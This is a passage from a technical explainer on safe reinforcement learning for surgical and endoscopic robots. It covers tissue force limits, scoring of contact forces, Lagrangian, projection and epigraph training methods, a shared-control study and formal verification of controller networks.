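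Robertshaw and colleagues started their force penalty at 0.85 N rather than 1.5 N, because the engineer who demonstrated the task in their simulator never exceeded 0.80 N. One time step at 1.5 N subtracts only 0.0065 points, while reaching the target earns 1 point, so this is a soft constraint.

### Other vessels, other instruments and the bowel

A force limit applies only to one instrument and one kind of tissue. The 0.70 N limit for a 0.4 mm needle can't be scaled by area to a colonoscope tip, because a needle pierces the wall, while a wide, blunt tip stretches it until the tissue splits. A tip about 12 mm wide has roughly 900 times the needle's cross-section, so scaling would allow 630 N, about the weight of an adult. Only an experiment with a blunt tip can show the force at which the tissue splits.

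A safe limit also depends on the patient's tissue. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 study that facial arteries differ from brain arteries. None of the limits comes from tests on an aneurysm or inflamed bowel, where a controller would need the most caution. Rupture is the worst result of pressing on a vessel wall, but Robertshaw and colleagues also list spasm that narrows the vessel, thickening of its lining over time, and tears in the inner layer that can send clots into the brain. These injuries can happen without a puncture, so even a perfectly measured puncture force may be too high a limit.

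Comparable numbers for the bowel are scarce. Huang and colleagues quote peak forces of about 33.5 N and 27.5 N from two studies of conventional colonoscopy. These are forces that doctors apply, not the force at which a colon tears. They are still a reason not to apply vessel limits to the bowel, because they are roughly 20 to 50 times the King's College London limits of 0.70 and 1.5 N. A colonoscope held to a vessel limit might never get past the first bend.

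The magnet that Huang and colleagues used pulled with at most about 6 N, which they note is well below the peak forces in ordinary practice. Without measurements of the force needed to tear human bowel with a tip of the right size, a developer can claim little more than that. A proper limit would probably also have to vary along the colon, because the wall is thinner at the caecum than elsewhere.

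### Scoring force over a whole procedure

Once there is a force limit, researchers still have to turn thousands of readings into a score. Consider a limit of 2 N and two hypothetical procedures, each lasting 10,000 time steps at ten steps per second, or about 17 minutes. In both, the force is 0.2 N nearly all the time, but it jumps to 3 N for a single step in the first procedure and stays at 2.1 N for 500 consecutive steps in the second.

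| Score | One sharp peak | One long push |
|---|---|---|
| Mean force | 0.20 N | 0.30 N |
| Root-mean-square force | 0.20 N | 0.51 N |
| Share of steps below 2 N | 99.99% | 95% |
| Longest stretch above 2 N | 0.1 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Peak force | 3.0 N | 2.1 N |

*Learning-based endovascular navigation through the use of non-rigid registration*, a 2018 catheter study, used root-mean-square force, an average that gives more weight to high readings. Even with that extra weight, a single peak among 10,000 readings does not visibly change the average.

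A score has to match the injury it represents. If this patient's tissue tears at 2.5 N, the first procedure has caused a perforation and the second has not, so only peak force ranks them correctly. If the danger is that steady pressure cuts off the tissue's blood supply, the second procedure is worse, and the score should measure how long the pressure lasts.

A score of 99.99% sounds excellent, yet it would stay at 99.99% if every one of 1,000 patients had one such peak. To keep these peaks to one procedure in 1,000, the share of steps below the limit would have to be at least 99.99999%. Nobody can judge safety from the seventh nine. It is clearer to count procedures in which the force exceeded the limit at any point:

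$$P\left(\max_{t} f_t > f_{\max}\right) \le \delta$$

This is the earlier risk limit δ, applied to exceeding the force limit instead of to perforation. Like the earlier limit, it has to hold for each type of patient.

Published scores often omit or obscure the peak force. Jianu's safety score is the share of steps below 2 N. The best-performing controller reached the target in every run but scored only about 45%, with a mean force above 2 N. The score doesn't show whether the other steps were at 2.1 N or 10 N.

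Kundrat and colleagues state in their abstract that the robot's maximum forces did not exceed 3 N, but this figure is the highest of their average peaks. The average peak for that task was 3.0 N with a standard deviation of 0.9 N, so some individual runs must have gone higher. Robertshaw and colleagues found that their force penalty lowered the mean force in new patients' vessels, in one comparison from 0.29 to 0.24 N. For peak forces, they give a single upper bound of 1.0 N for all controllers, with and without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty lowered the peaks.

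The sensor also limits what a score can show. In the 2026 study, Jackson and colleagues had ten specialists steer through a printed vessel model with eight force sensors in its walls. The average readings were 0.003 N by hand and 0.007 N with the robot, but each sensor was uncertain by 0.028 N, so these averages can't be distinguished from noise. The highest single reading is more informative. It was below 0.105 N, far under the 0.70 N limit, which supports the claim that the robot was gentle at those eight places. A hard push between two sensors could have gone unrecorded. A very short push can also be missed if the force rises and falls between two stored readings, which were a tenth of a second apart in the study by Kundrat and colleagues.

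### Why "no contact" can be the wrong rule

A designer without a reliable force limit may want to forbid contact altogether. This rule is easy to state, and a simulator can check it at every step. Corsi and colleagues similarly limited contact with the colon wall, but allowed some.

A complete ban on wall contact rarely works inside a narrow channel. A wire in an artery 2 mm wide can hardly avoid the wall, and clinicians use the wall to turn it. In one of the two aorta shapes that Jianu tested, the learned controllers also relied more on the vessel walls to make difficult turns. The only policy that satisfied a strict ban would be to stay at the entrance, so the objection about inaction applies again, here because contact is the wrong proxy for harm.

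Contact with the stomach wall can be necessary because the stomach is so wide. *Contact-Aided Navigation of Flexible Robotic Endoscope Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies an endoscope with a passive tube one metre long, and only the last 79 mm can bend. An average male stomach is about 190 mm long. Without support, the tube floats in the cavity and the tip can't reach some targets. If the tube braces against the stomach wall, the wall acts as a pivot and the tip can reach further.

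Ng and colleagues trained controllers to do this in a simulated stomach that deforms under pressure. Alternating forces moved the walls to imitate breathing and the stomach's own motion. They used PPO, and a run succeeded when the tip came within 3 mm of its target. The controller observed the direction and distance to the target, the speed of the tip, the lengths of the steering cables and its previous push or pull on the tube. Some versions also received the contact force and a signal for whether the endoscope was touching the wall. The reward at each step was

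$$r_t = -\text{distance to target} + \begin{cases} 10{,}000 & \text{if the tip is within 3 mm of the target} \\ -10{,}000 & \text{if the tip leaves the permitted area} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They compared five controllers, first in a still and a moving stomach, then with new targets and two or three times the usual wall forces. The table gives the success rates.

| Trained in | Observes contact force | Still stomach | Moving stomach | New targets, double forces | New targets, triple forces |
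|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty space | No | 26.2% | 34.5% | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Still stomach | No | 98% | 81.5% | 75.6% | 68.8% |
| Still stomach | Yes | 100% | 100% | 81% | 78% |
| Moving stomach | No | 91.8% | 97.8% | 71.3% | 55% |
| Moving stomach | Yes | 100% | 100% | 84.5% | 85% |

Observing force made a larger difference than training in a moving stomach. In the hardest test, it raised the success rate of the controller trained in a moving stomach from 55% to 85%. Among the controllers that observed force, training in a moving stomach instead of a still one added only 7 percentage points. The controller trained in empty space reached 98.3% of its targets there but missed most of its targets in the stomach. It had no rule against touching the wall, so its failure doesn't directly test a no-contact rule, but it shows that skill in free space is of little use once walls get in the way.

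Ng and colleagues did not limit how hard the endoscope pushes. The reward contains no term for force, so a faster route scores higher even if it needs a harder push. The force rose as the tip approached its target, mainly because more of the passive tube was pressing on the stomach wall. They plot that force on a normalised scale, so it can't be compared with a limit in newtons.

Their force signal would also be a poor basis for a limit because it is the resultant, the vector sum of all the contact forces. If the tube wedges between two opposite walls and presses on each with 4 N, the forces cancel and the resultant is zero. A usable rule would cap the force at every point along the endoscope, with separate limits for the tip and the tube, and would forbid contact only in no-go zones. A real endoscope would need sensors along its whole length to apply this rule, but the contact forces are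 already available in simulation, so researchers could test it there now. Ng and colleagues leave the prevention of tissue injury to future work, and it is unknown how much of the 85% would remain under a force limit.

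## Training a controller under a safety limit

An engineer can add a force limit to a controller, such as the one for Ng and colleagues' stomach endoscope, using any of four kinds of training, which guarantee quite different things.

| Method | What training does | What it promises if training succeeds | What the promise depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Subtracts points for each unsafe step | The highest average score, with no limit on unsafe steps | A penalty of the right size |
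| Constrained Markov decision process | Maximises reward while holding the average cost under a limit | An average cost within the limit | Patients who resemble the training models |
| Projection | Replaces each unsafe action with a nearby safe one | No unsafe step, even during training | An accurate boundary, and an accurate model of how the robot responds to commands |
| Epigraph method | Looks for the best task performance that needs no violation | No violation at any step | Accurate estimates of the worst violation still to come |

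No fixed penalty ranks the safer policy first in every case, as routes A to D illustrated. The other three methods are designed to work without one.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward and the cost apart. Each time step has a reward and a cost, for example 1 when the scope touches the wall and 0 when it doesn't. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π over an episode, J_C(π) for its expected total cost, and d for the limit. The problem is then

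$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

PPO can only maximise a single number, so the limit has to become part of that number. The usual way is to form the Lagrangian, named after the mathematician Lagrange, with a multiplier λ that is never negative:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

Suppose we fix a policy and choose λ to minimize L. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and L falls without bound as λ grows. If the policy stays within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the plain reward. The policy with the highest minimum L is therefore the best policy within the limit.

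Training works in the opposite order, holding λ fixed while it improves the policy and then adjusting λ. In many optimisation problems, changing the order changes the answer. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 proof that both orders give the same answer in constrained reinforcement learning, so in principle the method can solve the original problem exactly.

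While λ is fixed, the term λd is a constant and doesn't affect which policy is best. The policy then maximizes the reward minus λ points for each unit of cost, which is an ordinary penalty. The engineer sets the limit, and the training software sets the size of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a "learned price of constraint violation". In PPO, the change takes a few lines of code. PPO scores each action by its advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected, and Lagrangian PPO subtracts λ times the same quantity for cost.

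After each batch of episodes, the software measures the average cost and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(\text{average cost} - d)\bigr)$$

where η sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose the limit is 500 contact steps, η is 0.00001 and λ starts at zero. A batch that averages 1,500 contact steps raises λ to 0.01, so each contact step now costs 0.01 points. If the next batch averages 1,000, λ rises to 0.015. If the one after that averages 400, λ drops slightly, to 0.014, and the policy can afford a little more contact again.

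### The Verona colonoscopy controller

In 2023, Corsi and colleagues used Lagrangian PPO to steer their simulated capsule through the colon. They built four colon models from CT scans, with walls that deform on contact. The simulator divides the camera image into a four-by-four grid and gives the policy the average brightness of each square. A bright square usually means the wall is close, because the wall reflects the endoscope's light. The policy uses these 16 numbers to pick one of five actions: turn up, down, left or right, or stop turning.

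The capsule moves forward at 3 mm per second whatever the policy picks. It can turn round, but it can't stop or back out, which would be the safest response to a lost view. No training method can add those actions. The paper gives the turning speed as 0.017 radians (about one degree) per second. At that speed a right-angle turn would take about 90 seconds and 28 cm of travel, so the figure is more likely one degree per time step.

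The reward at each step is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the capsule reaches the end of the colon} \\ -0.01 & \text{if it touches the wall} \\ -0.001 \times \text{distance to the end} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As printed, the reward formula applies only one line at a time, so a capsule that touches the wall avoids the distance penalty for that step. Whether contact is penalised more than free movement then depends on the unit of distance, which the paper doesn't give. In metres, a capsule 1 m from the end loses 0.001 points per free step and ten times as much per step in contact. In millimetres, it loses 1 point per free step and only a hundredth as much per step in contact. Corsi and colleagues describe the distance penalty as additional, so their software may add the two terms instead. Designers can easily miss a flaw of this kind, and a separate limit on contact guards against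 it.

In the paper, each time step in contact with the wall has a cost of 1, and the limit is 500. Since 1,000 contact steps cancel the 10 points for reaching the end, a policy exactly at the limit loses half of that bonus. The paper doesn't give the length of a time step. The limit would allow 50 seconds of contact at ten steps a second, or 10 seconds at fifty. The printed formula for the Lagrangian has the minimum and maximum swapped, so optimizing it as written would favor a policy with a low reward that exceeds the limit.

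Corsi and colleagues averaged the training curves over ten runs with different random starts. Lagrangian PPO brought the contact count below 500 after about 300 episodes, while ordinary PPO stayed above it. Both reached similarly high rewards by about episode 400. In the navigation tests, both reached the end of all four colons every time.

That 100% success rate comes from a selected group of policies. Corsi and colleagues trained 5,000 policies on the hardest colon model, kept the best 300 by success rate and number of collisions, and then tested those on the other three models. Testing on held-out anatomies makes the result more convincing, but after such a selection, the success rate is weak evidence of how reliably one training run produces a good controller.

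They also measured how far the capsule travelled, which the table gives as a share of the colon's centreline. The table includes an earlier version of PPO with a reward for keeping the lumen in the middle of the picture.

| Colon model | Lagrangian PPO | PPO | PPO with a centring reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon 0 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Colon 1 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Colon 2 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
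| Colon 3 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Lagrangian PPO took the shortest path in three of the four colons, so limiting contact did not force the capsule into detours. Corsi and colleagues treat a shorter path as better. But every path-length value is below 1, which means the capsules cut corners, bringing the tip closer to the inner wall of the bend. Corsi and colleagues warn about this same bias in older controllers that steer toward the darkest point in the image. Without contact counts or forces for each colon, the short paths are weak evidence of careful steering.

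### What an average limit lets through

Suppose a policy completes nine episodes without touching the wall and spends 5,000 time steps pressed against it in the tenth. It averages 500 time steps of contact per episode, so it meets the Verona limit. A policy with 500 brief touches in every episode also meets the limit, and the two look the same on the cost curve. Corsi and colleagues knew that a limit on the average does not guarantee safety at any particular moment, so they treated it as a soft constraint and checked the policies by formal verification afterwards. Only 3 of the 300 Lagrangian policies passed.

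The average cost can improve while the tail of the distribution barely changes. *Saute RL* (2022) compares methods on a benchmark in which a simulated car drives to a target among hazards. The costs below come from the training data.

| Method | Average cost | Exceeded in 1 episode in 10 | Exceeded in 1 episode in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
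| Lagrangian with a faster-reacting multiplier | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary Lagrangian method cut the average by 16% but hardly changed the bad episodes. The faster-reacting version had an even lower average, but its worst hundredth of episodes was worse than with no constraint at all. The last column matters most for a patient, and a Lagrangian method doesn't control it. Sauté, the method the paper proposes, adds the unspent part of the cost allowance to what the policy observes, so the policy can become more careful as the allowance runs out.

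### Replacing unsafe actions

Projection deals with one action at a time. Suppose the tip is touching the wall, and let n be the direction straight into it, as a vector of length 1. If the policy commands a velocity a, the projected command is

$$a_{\text{safe}} = a - \max(0,\; n \cdot a)\, n$$

The product n · a is the part of the velocity that points into the wall. If the policy commands 4 mm per second into the wall and 3 mm per second along it, the robot moves only along the wall, at 3 mm per second. The robot carries out a command to pull away unchanged, because n · a is then negative.

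The directions that run along a boundary form its tangent space, but a straight step in one of these directions still runs slightly into a curved wall. In a lumen with a radius of 20 mm, a 2 mm step along the tangent ends about 0.1 mm inside the wall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier method, ATACOM, which adds corrections to keep such errors from accumulating. ATACOM also tracks the remaining distance to each boundary, so the policy can move freely where there is room. In their experiments, the approach worked on a real robot arm playing air hockey. The policy could try arbitrary actions while it learned, because the correction kept each one within the constraints.

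A table with straight edges is an easy first test. According to AIhub's *robot reinforcement learning safety in real world applications* (2021), ATACOM also needs a model of the robot's dynamics or a separate tracking controller to turn the corrected movement into motor commands. A rigid arm has one, but pushing a flexible endoscope at the base may only enlarge a loop, so the command that moves the tip 3 mm along the wall is often unknown.

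In surgery, the safety limit may be unknown. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learn From Safe Experience*, proposed a method for learning it, called safe experience reshaping. The method estimates the geometry of the constraint, projects each unsafe action onto the tangent space of that estimate, and trains the policy on the corrected examples. They tested it on surgery-like tasks, including cutting in two dimensions and debridement (the removal of damaged tissue) in three. It broke the constraints less often, succeeded more often and learned faster than five other methods, including reward penalties and Lagrangian training.

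Fan and colleagues gave up part of the safety guarantee to achieve this. If the estimated boundary lies 2 mm beyond the real one, the projection will accept movements into tissue as safe. A policy trained only on safe examples can also choose an unsafe action later, unless the projection stays on during the procedure as a safety filter.

Later projects have developed both parts of this idea. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to ATACOM's tangent spaces to make exploration more efficient. *SSP* (2026), a surgical method, limits both the instrument's behaviour and its position. On simulated tasks such as picking up a needle, it succeeded about as often as unconstrained methods.

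### Why multipliers become unstable near zero

If an average of 500 contact steps is too many, the limit can be lowered to 50 and then to zero, but Lagrangian training gets worse as the limit falls.

Part of the problem occurs at any limit, because the update rule keeps raising λ while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. λ is therefore at its peak when the cost reaches the limit, and the policy becomes more cautious than it needs to be. Then λ falls, the cost rises above the limit again, and the cycle repeats. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found overshoot or oscillation in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. The convergence proofs don't rule this out, because they assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, which leaves time for many unsafe policies during training.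 Those policies hurt nobody in a simulator, but if training stops while the cost is above the limit, the engineer is left with one of them.

The same oscillation occurs in thermostats and cruise control, and Stooke and colleagues applied the standard engineering remedy. Their rule sets the multiplier λ using the running total of past excess cost, the excess in the current batch, and any increase since the previous batch. The last term raises the penalty when the cost is rising towards the limit but still below it. The oscillations mostly disappeared, but the method adds two settings to tune, as *CSPO* (2026) notes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbance that the reward exerts on the cost, so that the multiplier can compensate for it. Its experiments are also all in simulation.

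An independent comparison by Spoor and colleagues is less encouraging. Across 2,480 training runs on eight benchmark tasks, no update rule was consistently best. In one task, a point-like robot drives to goals among hazards, with a cost limit of 10. The ordinary rule gave an average cost of 9.1 and a reward of 6.6. The rule from Stooke and colleagues gave a reward of 22.3, but its cost was 27.5, nearly three times the limit. Spoor and colleagues used the same settings for every task and left out the term that reacts to increases in cost. Better tuning would probably have helped, but a hospital should not have to trust that the multiplier was tuned well.

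In the same task, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the reward under the ordinary rule by 71%. In a harder task, where the robot has to press buttons, the reward fell from 5.6 to 0.5, close to what the robot would get by standing still.

When the limit is exactly zero, the update rule can raise λ but never lower it. The cost counts unsafe steps, so the average cost can't fall below the limit, and every batch with a violation raises λ further. The part of each policy update that comes from cost is proportional to λ, so even after a long run of safe batches, one unsafe episode can change the policy so much that it loses skills it had already learned.

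Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + λ to keep the updates at a constant size. At λ = 99, the reward has a weight of 1% and the cost 99%. So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that although the updates stay small, the task has almost no influence on them, and because λ never falls, that influence doesn't recover.

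Some published software avoids the instability by barely changing the multiplier λ. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) reports that the official version of one Lagrangian method updates λ with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, so λ's starting value largely decides the outcome, as it would with a fixed penalty.

### The epigraph method

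The epigraph method also turns a constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones, but it adds its extra variable instead of multiplying by it. Let J(π) be the task loss, such as the number of time steps needed to clear a bend, and let h(π) be the highest contact force in the episode minus the force limit. A policy is safe when h(π) is zero or less. The method introduces a budget z for the task loss and looks for the smallest one that satisfies

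$$\min_{\pi}\; \max\bigl\{\, h(\pi),\; J(\pi) - z \,\bigr\} \le 0$$

The larger of the two terms can be zero or less only if both are, so the policy has to be safe and also finish within the budget. (The epigraph of a function is the region on and above its graph, and the condition J(π) ≤ z places the budget there.)

In the first section's example, one policy pushes into the wall at the bend and takes 40 steps, while the careful one takes 70. Suppose their peak forces are 1.4 N and 0.5 N. With a limit of 1 N, h is 0.4 for the pushing policy and −0.5 for the careful one.

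| Budget z | Pushing policy: larger of 0.4 and 40 − z | Careful policy: larger of −0.5 and 70 − z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 20 | Neither is zero or less, so the budget is too small |
| 70 | 0.4 | 0 | The careful policy qualifies |
| 100 | 0.4 | −0.5 | The careful policy qualifies |

The careful policy has the smallest workable budget, 70. The pushing policy stays at 0.4 however large the budget becomes. This approach does not require anyone to decide how many points a newton is worth. It puts safety before the task and limits peak force rather than average force.

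During training, the software picks budgets z at random and gives them to the policy as an extra input, so a single network learns the behaviour for many budgets. After each step, it subtracts the loss from the remaining budget. An update makes the policy safer when h is the larger term and better at the task when J − z is larger. The budget determines which term is larger but doesn't multiply either one, so the updates stay the same size even when the limit allows no violation at all. During use, the controller searches for the smallest budget at which a second network predicts no violation for the rest of the episode.

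So and Fan tried the method on simulated systems up to an F-16 fighter jet. Zhang, So and colleagues extended it to groups of robots and compared it with fixed penalties and Lagrangian training on eight simulated tasks. With small penalties, the robots often broke the safety rules. With large penalties, the robots in a corridor task stayed safe but did not pursue the goal, which is the problem raised in the objection from inaction. The epigraph method was about as safe as the most cautious alternatives and performed the tasks much better, using the same settings for every task. In hardware tests, three small drones crossed a corridor without a safety violation in all 16 runs.

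*Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) removed the epigraph form from a similar method and treated collisions as a penalty instead. The network's estimates of future loss were then wrong by a large factor, and its actions became erratic. Instability can also have causes other than a growing multiplier. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* traces it to the irregular shape of the Lagrangian, whose many hills and valleys can trap the search or send it in the wrong direction. Neural networks make most objectives irregular.

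The epigraph method enforces a hard constraint in theory, but it relies on a network's estimate of the worst violation still to come, which can be wrong. Zhang, So and colleagues allow for this error with a buffer, so that the controller acts as if the limit were stricter than it is. In a task where robots had to form a line, 93.4% of them stayed safe without a buffer and all of them did with the largest one, but the task loss rose by about a quarter. The 100% result comes from a few dozen starting positions, so it does not prove that the controller is always safe.

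### A shared-control test with two operators

The epigraph method reached surgical robotics with *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (Zhang, Handwerker and Varga, 2026), which applies it to an instrument that a person and a robot steer together. Each can push with at most 0.04 N in each direction, and the simulator adds the two forces. The instrument has to follow a straight line, get round a rigid obstacle without a prescribed path, and return to the line, as it might before touching any tissue.

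The study compared the epigraph method with two penalty methods, MADDPG and rMAPPO (a variant of PPO for several controllers). All three trained on the same task, but the penalty methods lost points for coming close to the obstacle, while the epigraph method treated any distance below 0.5 mm as a violation. The study didn't include a Lagrangian method, so it can't show whether the epigraph method beats one in surgery.

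Training also needs a simulated human, which was either a fixed formula that pulls the instrument along the line like a damped spring or a second policy that learned alongside the robot. The table compares rMAPPO with the epigraph method in simulation. The first three rows come from training with the second policy, and the last from training with the fixed formula.

| Obstacle | Method | Steps within 10 mm of the line | Steps within 7.5 mm of the obstacle | Steps inside the obstacle |
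|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | rMAPPO | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| | Epigraph | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Cube | rMAPPO | 38% | 2.3% | 0% |
| | Epigraph | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shifted cube, after training on the sphere | rMAPPO | 30% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| | Epigraph | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Hollow cone with holes | rMAPPO | 80% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| | Epigraph | 36% | 0.3% | 0% |

The epigraph policies avoided every collision by staying well clear of the obstacle. The shifted cube is the most interesting case because neither method had trained on it, and there rMAPPO cut into the obstacle while the epigraph policy went around it. MADDPG didn't collide in these tests either, but it completed only about 60% of the path past the shifted cube and the cone. An instrument can score highly for following the line even if it stops partway along it.

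The safety limit slowed the task somewhat in simulation. On the sphere with the fixed partner, the epigraph policy averaged 1,025 steps (about 17 seconds) and rMAPPO averaged 897 (about 15 seconds). Neither came within 7.5 mm of the sphere, so the extra two seconds had no measurable benefit there. On the hollow cone, no run of any method came within the required 10 mm of the goal, although rMAPPO and the epigraph method missed by little more than a millimetre.

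Keeping a wide clearance also requires open space. On the cone, the epigraph policy's root-mean-square deviation from the line was about 26 mm, far more than an artery 2 mm wide allows. Inside a lumen, the constraint would have to limit force while allowing contact, and nobody has published that experiment with an epigraph method.

Zhang, Handwerker and Varga then froze the robot policies and replaced the simulated partner with a real person, who moved the instrument with a hand-held device. Two operators each completed five episodes with each of six policies, for a total of 60. The sphere was the obstacle in all of them.

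| Method | Partner during training | Successful episodes | Mean steps | Steps within 7.5 mm of the obstacle | Steps inside the obstacle | Human and robot forces opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 551 | 3.7% | 1.9% | 59% |
| MADDPG | Learned | 9 of 10 | 787 | 1.1% | 0% | 90% |
| rMAPPO | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 625 | 4.1% | 2.1% | 69% |
| rMAPPO | Learned | 7 of 10 | 899 | 3.7% | 0.4% | 99.7% |
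| Epigraph | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 543 | 0.2% | 0% | 26% |
| Epigraph | Learned | 10 of 10 | 668 | 1.0% | 0% | 94% |

The two penalty methods avoided this same sphere in simulation with the fixed partner, but both hit it when people were at the controls. The epigraph policies still avoided it and were no longer slower. The epigraph version trained with the fixed partner had the lowest mean number of steps of all six, though its lead over MADDPG is far too small to be meaningful.

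These results are encouraging, but there are very few of them. If the true collision rate were one in ten episodes, 20 epigraph episodes would still all be collision-free about 12% of the time. The researchers had also calibrated the device using movements from the same two people, so the study did not test it on new users. The obstacle was rigid, so the study measured distance to a shape rather than force on tissue.

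The last column may matter as much to a surgeon as the collisions do. Every policy that had trained with a learned partner spent most of the time pushing against the real one, including the epigraph policy, which had a perfect safety record. The device could not measure the operator's hand force, so the researchers calculated it from the gap between the hand and the instrument, but the difference between 26% and 94% is too large to be explained by errors in that calculation. The robot had learned to work with a partner that adapted to it during training, rather than with the surgeon.

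## Verifying a trained controller before use

A controller can stay within its average contact limit and still turn into the wall whenever it receives one particular image. More test episodes reveal this only if they produce that image. Formal verification mathematically checks the trained network for every input in a chosen range, including those that no test has produced.

### Searching for a counterexample

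Verification requires a trained network and a safety property, which specifies a range of inputs and an output the network must never give for any of them. The Verona colonoscopy controller receives 16 brightness values, and one of its properties is roughly "when the top edge of the picture is bright and the rest is dark, never turn up". The network scores five actions and the policy picks the highest-scoring one, so the forbidden output is any set of scores in which "up" is the highest.

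Write f for the network, X for the input range and Y for the forbidden outputs. The verification software then has to settle whether

$$\exists\, x \in X \ \text{ such that } \ f(x) \in Y$$

Any such x is a counterexample, a specific image for which the policy violates the property. If the software proves that no counterexample exists, the property holds for the whole range. On hard problems, the software may run out of time before it finds a counterexample or proves that there is none.

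Checking every possible image is impractical. Even with only ten brightness levels per square, 16 squares allow 10¹⁶ images, which would take about 300 years to check at a million per second. The software therefore has to check whole ranges of images at once.

### Interval propagation by hand

Suppose a much smaller controller receives only two numbers, the brightness of the upper half of the picture (x₁) and of the lower half (x₂), each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, and two outputs, the scores for turning down and turning up:

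$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - 2x_2)$$

$$\text{down} = h_1 + h_2 \qquad \text{up} = 1 - h_2$$

Many larger networks repeat the same two operations, a weighted sum and a cut-off at zero. When x₁ is between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.6, the wall is close to the upper edge, so the property to check is that "up" never scores higher than "down" in that range.

Interval propagation calculates the lowest and highest values each number in the network could take, one layer at a time. A sum is lowest when every added term is at its lowest and every subtracted term is at its highest, and highest when the reverse is true.

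Before the cut-off, h₂ is at least 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.4 and at most 1 − 2 × 0 = 1, so after the cut-off it lies between 0 and 1. h₁ lies between 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 and 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The score for "down", h₁ + h₂, is therefore between 0.8 and 2.6, and the score for "up", 1 − h₂, is between 0 and 1. These ranges overlap, so "up" could still win on this calculation.

But no image in the range gives "down" a score of 0.8, and the true minimum is 1.2. A score of 0.8 would require h₁ to be at its lowest, which happens only when the lower half of the picture is black, and h₂ to be zero, which happens only when the brightness of the lower half is at least 0.4. Interval propagation allows this impossible combination because it treats the two neurons as independent, even though both depend on the same picture.

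Splitting the range reduces this error because the pictures assumed for the two neurons can differ less within a smaller range. The table shows the calculation repeated with the brightness range of the lower half split at 0.3.

| | x₂ from 0 to 0.6 | x₂ from 0 to 0.3 | x₂ from 0.3 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| h₂ | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Score for "down" | 0.8 to 2.6 | 1.0 to 2.3 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
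| Score for "up" | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Result | Undecided | "Down" always wins | "Down" always wins |

The property holds in both halves, so it holds for every picture in the original range.

*Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, presents ProVe, a verification tool built on this idea. ProVe keeps splitting each undecided piece until the property holds or fails everywhere in it, or the piece reaches a minimum size. In the ProVe paper, "SAT" means that a property holds, whereas in the colonoscopy study it means that the property has a counterexample, so readers comparing results across papers should check how each one uses the term.

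### What more inputs cost

Every round of splitting can double the number of pieces. Halving each input's range once gives four pieces for a network with two inputs and 65,536 for a network with 16. Halving each range again gives the 16-input network more than four billion. A good tool splits only the undecided pieces and calculates tighter bounds than plain intervals do, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

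Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, measured this growth on small networks with two layers of 32 neurons. They tried to calculate the exact share of inputs that break a property, which is harder than finding a single counterexample. The calculation took between 196 and 234 minutes with two inputs, and hadn't finished after 24 hours with five or ten. A randomised version took about two hours for five inputs and five hours for ten. It placed the share within a range 3 to 5 percentage points wide, with at least 99% confidence.

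Corsi and colleagues reduced the Verona controller's camera image to 16 numbers, partly to keep verification manageable. A controller that received every pixel might steer better, but it would be far harder to check over ranges this wide.

### How much of the range is unsafe

If the 1 in the formula for "up" in the small network above is changed to 1.5, the property fails. For example, when the upper half has a brightness of 0.8 and the lower half 0.5, "down" scores 1.3 and "up" scores 1.5. A yes-or-no check would stop at that counterexample, so it wouldn't show whether the property fails in a small part of the range or all of it, or which of two failing policies is worse.

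The violation rate measures how much of the range is unsafe:

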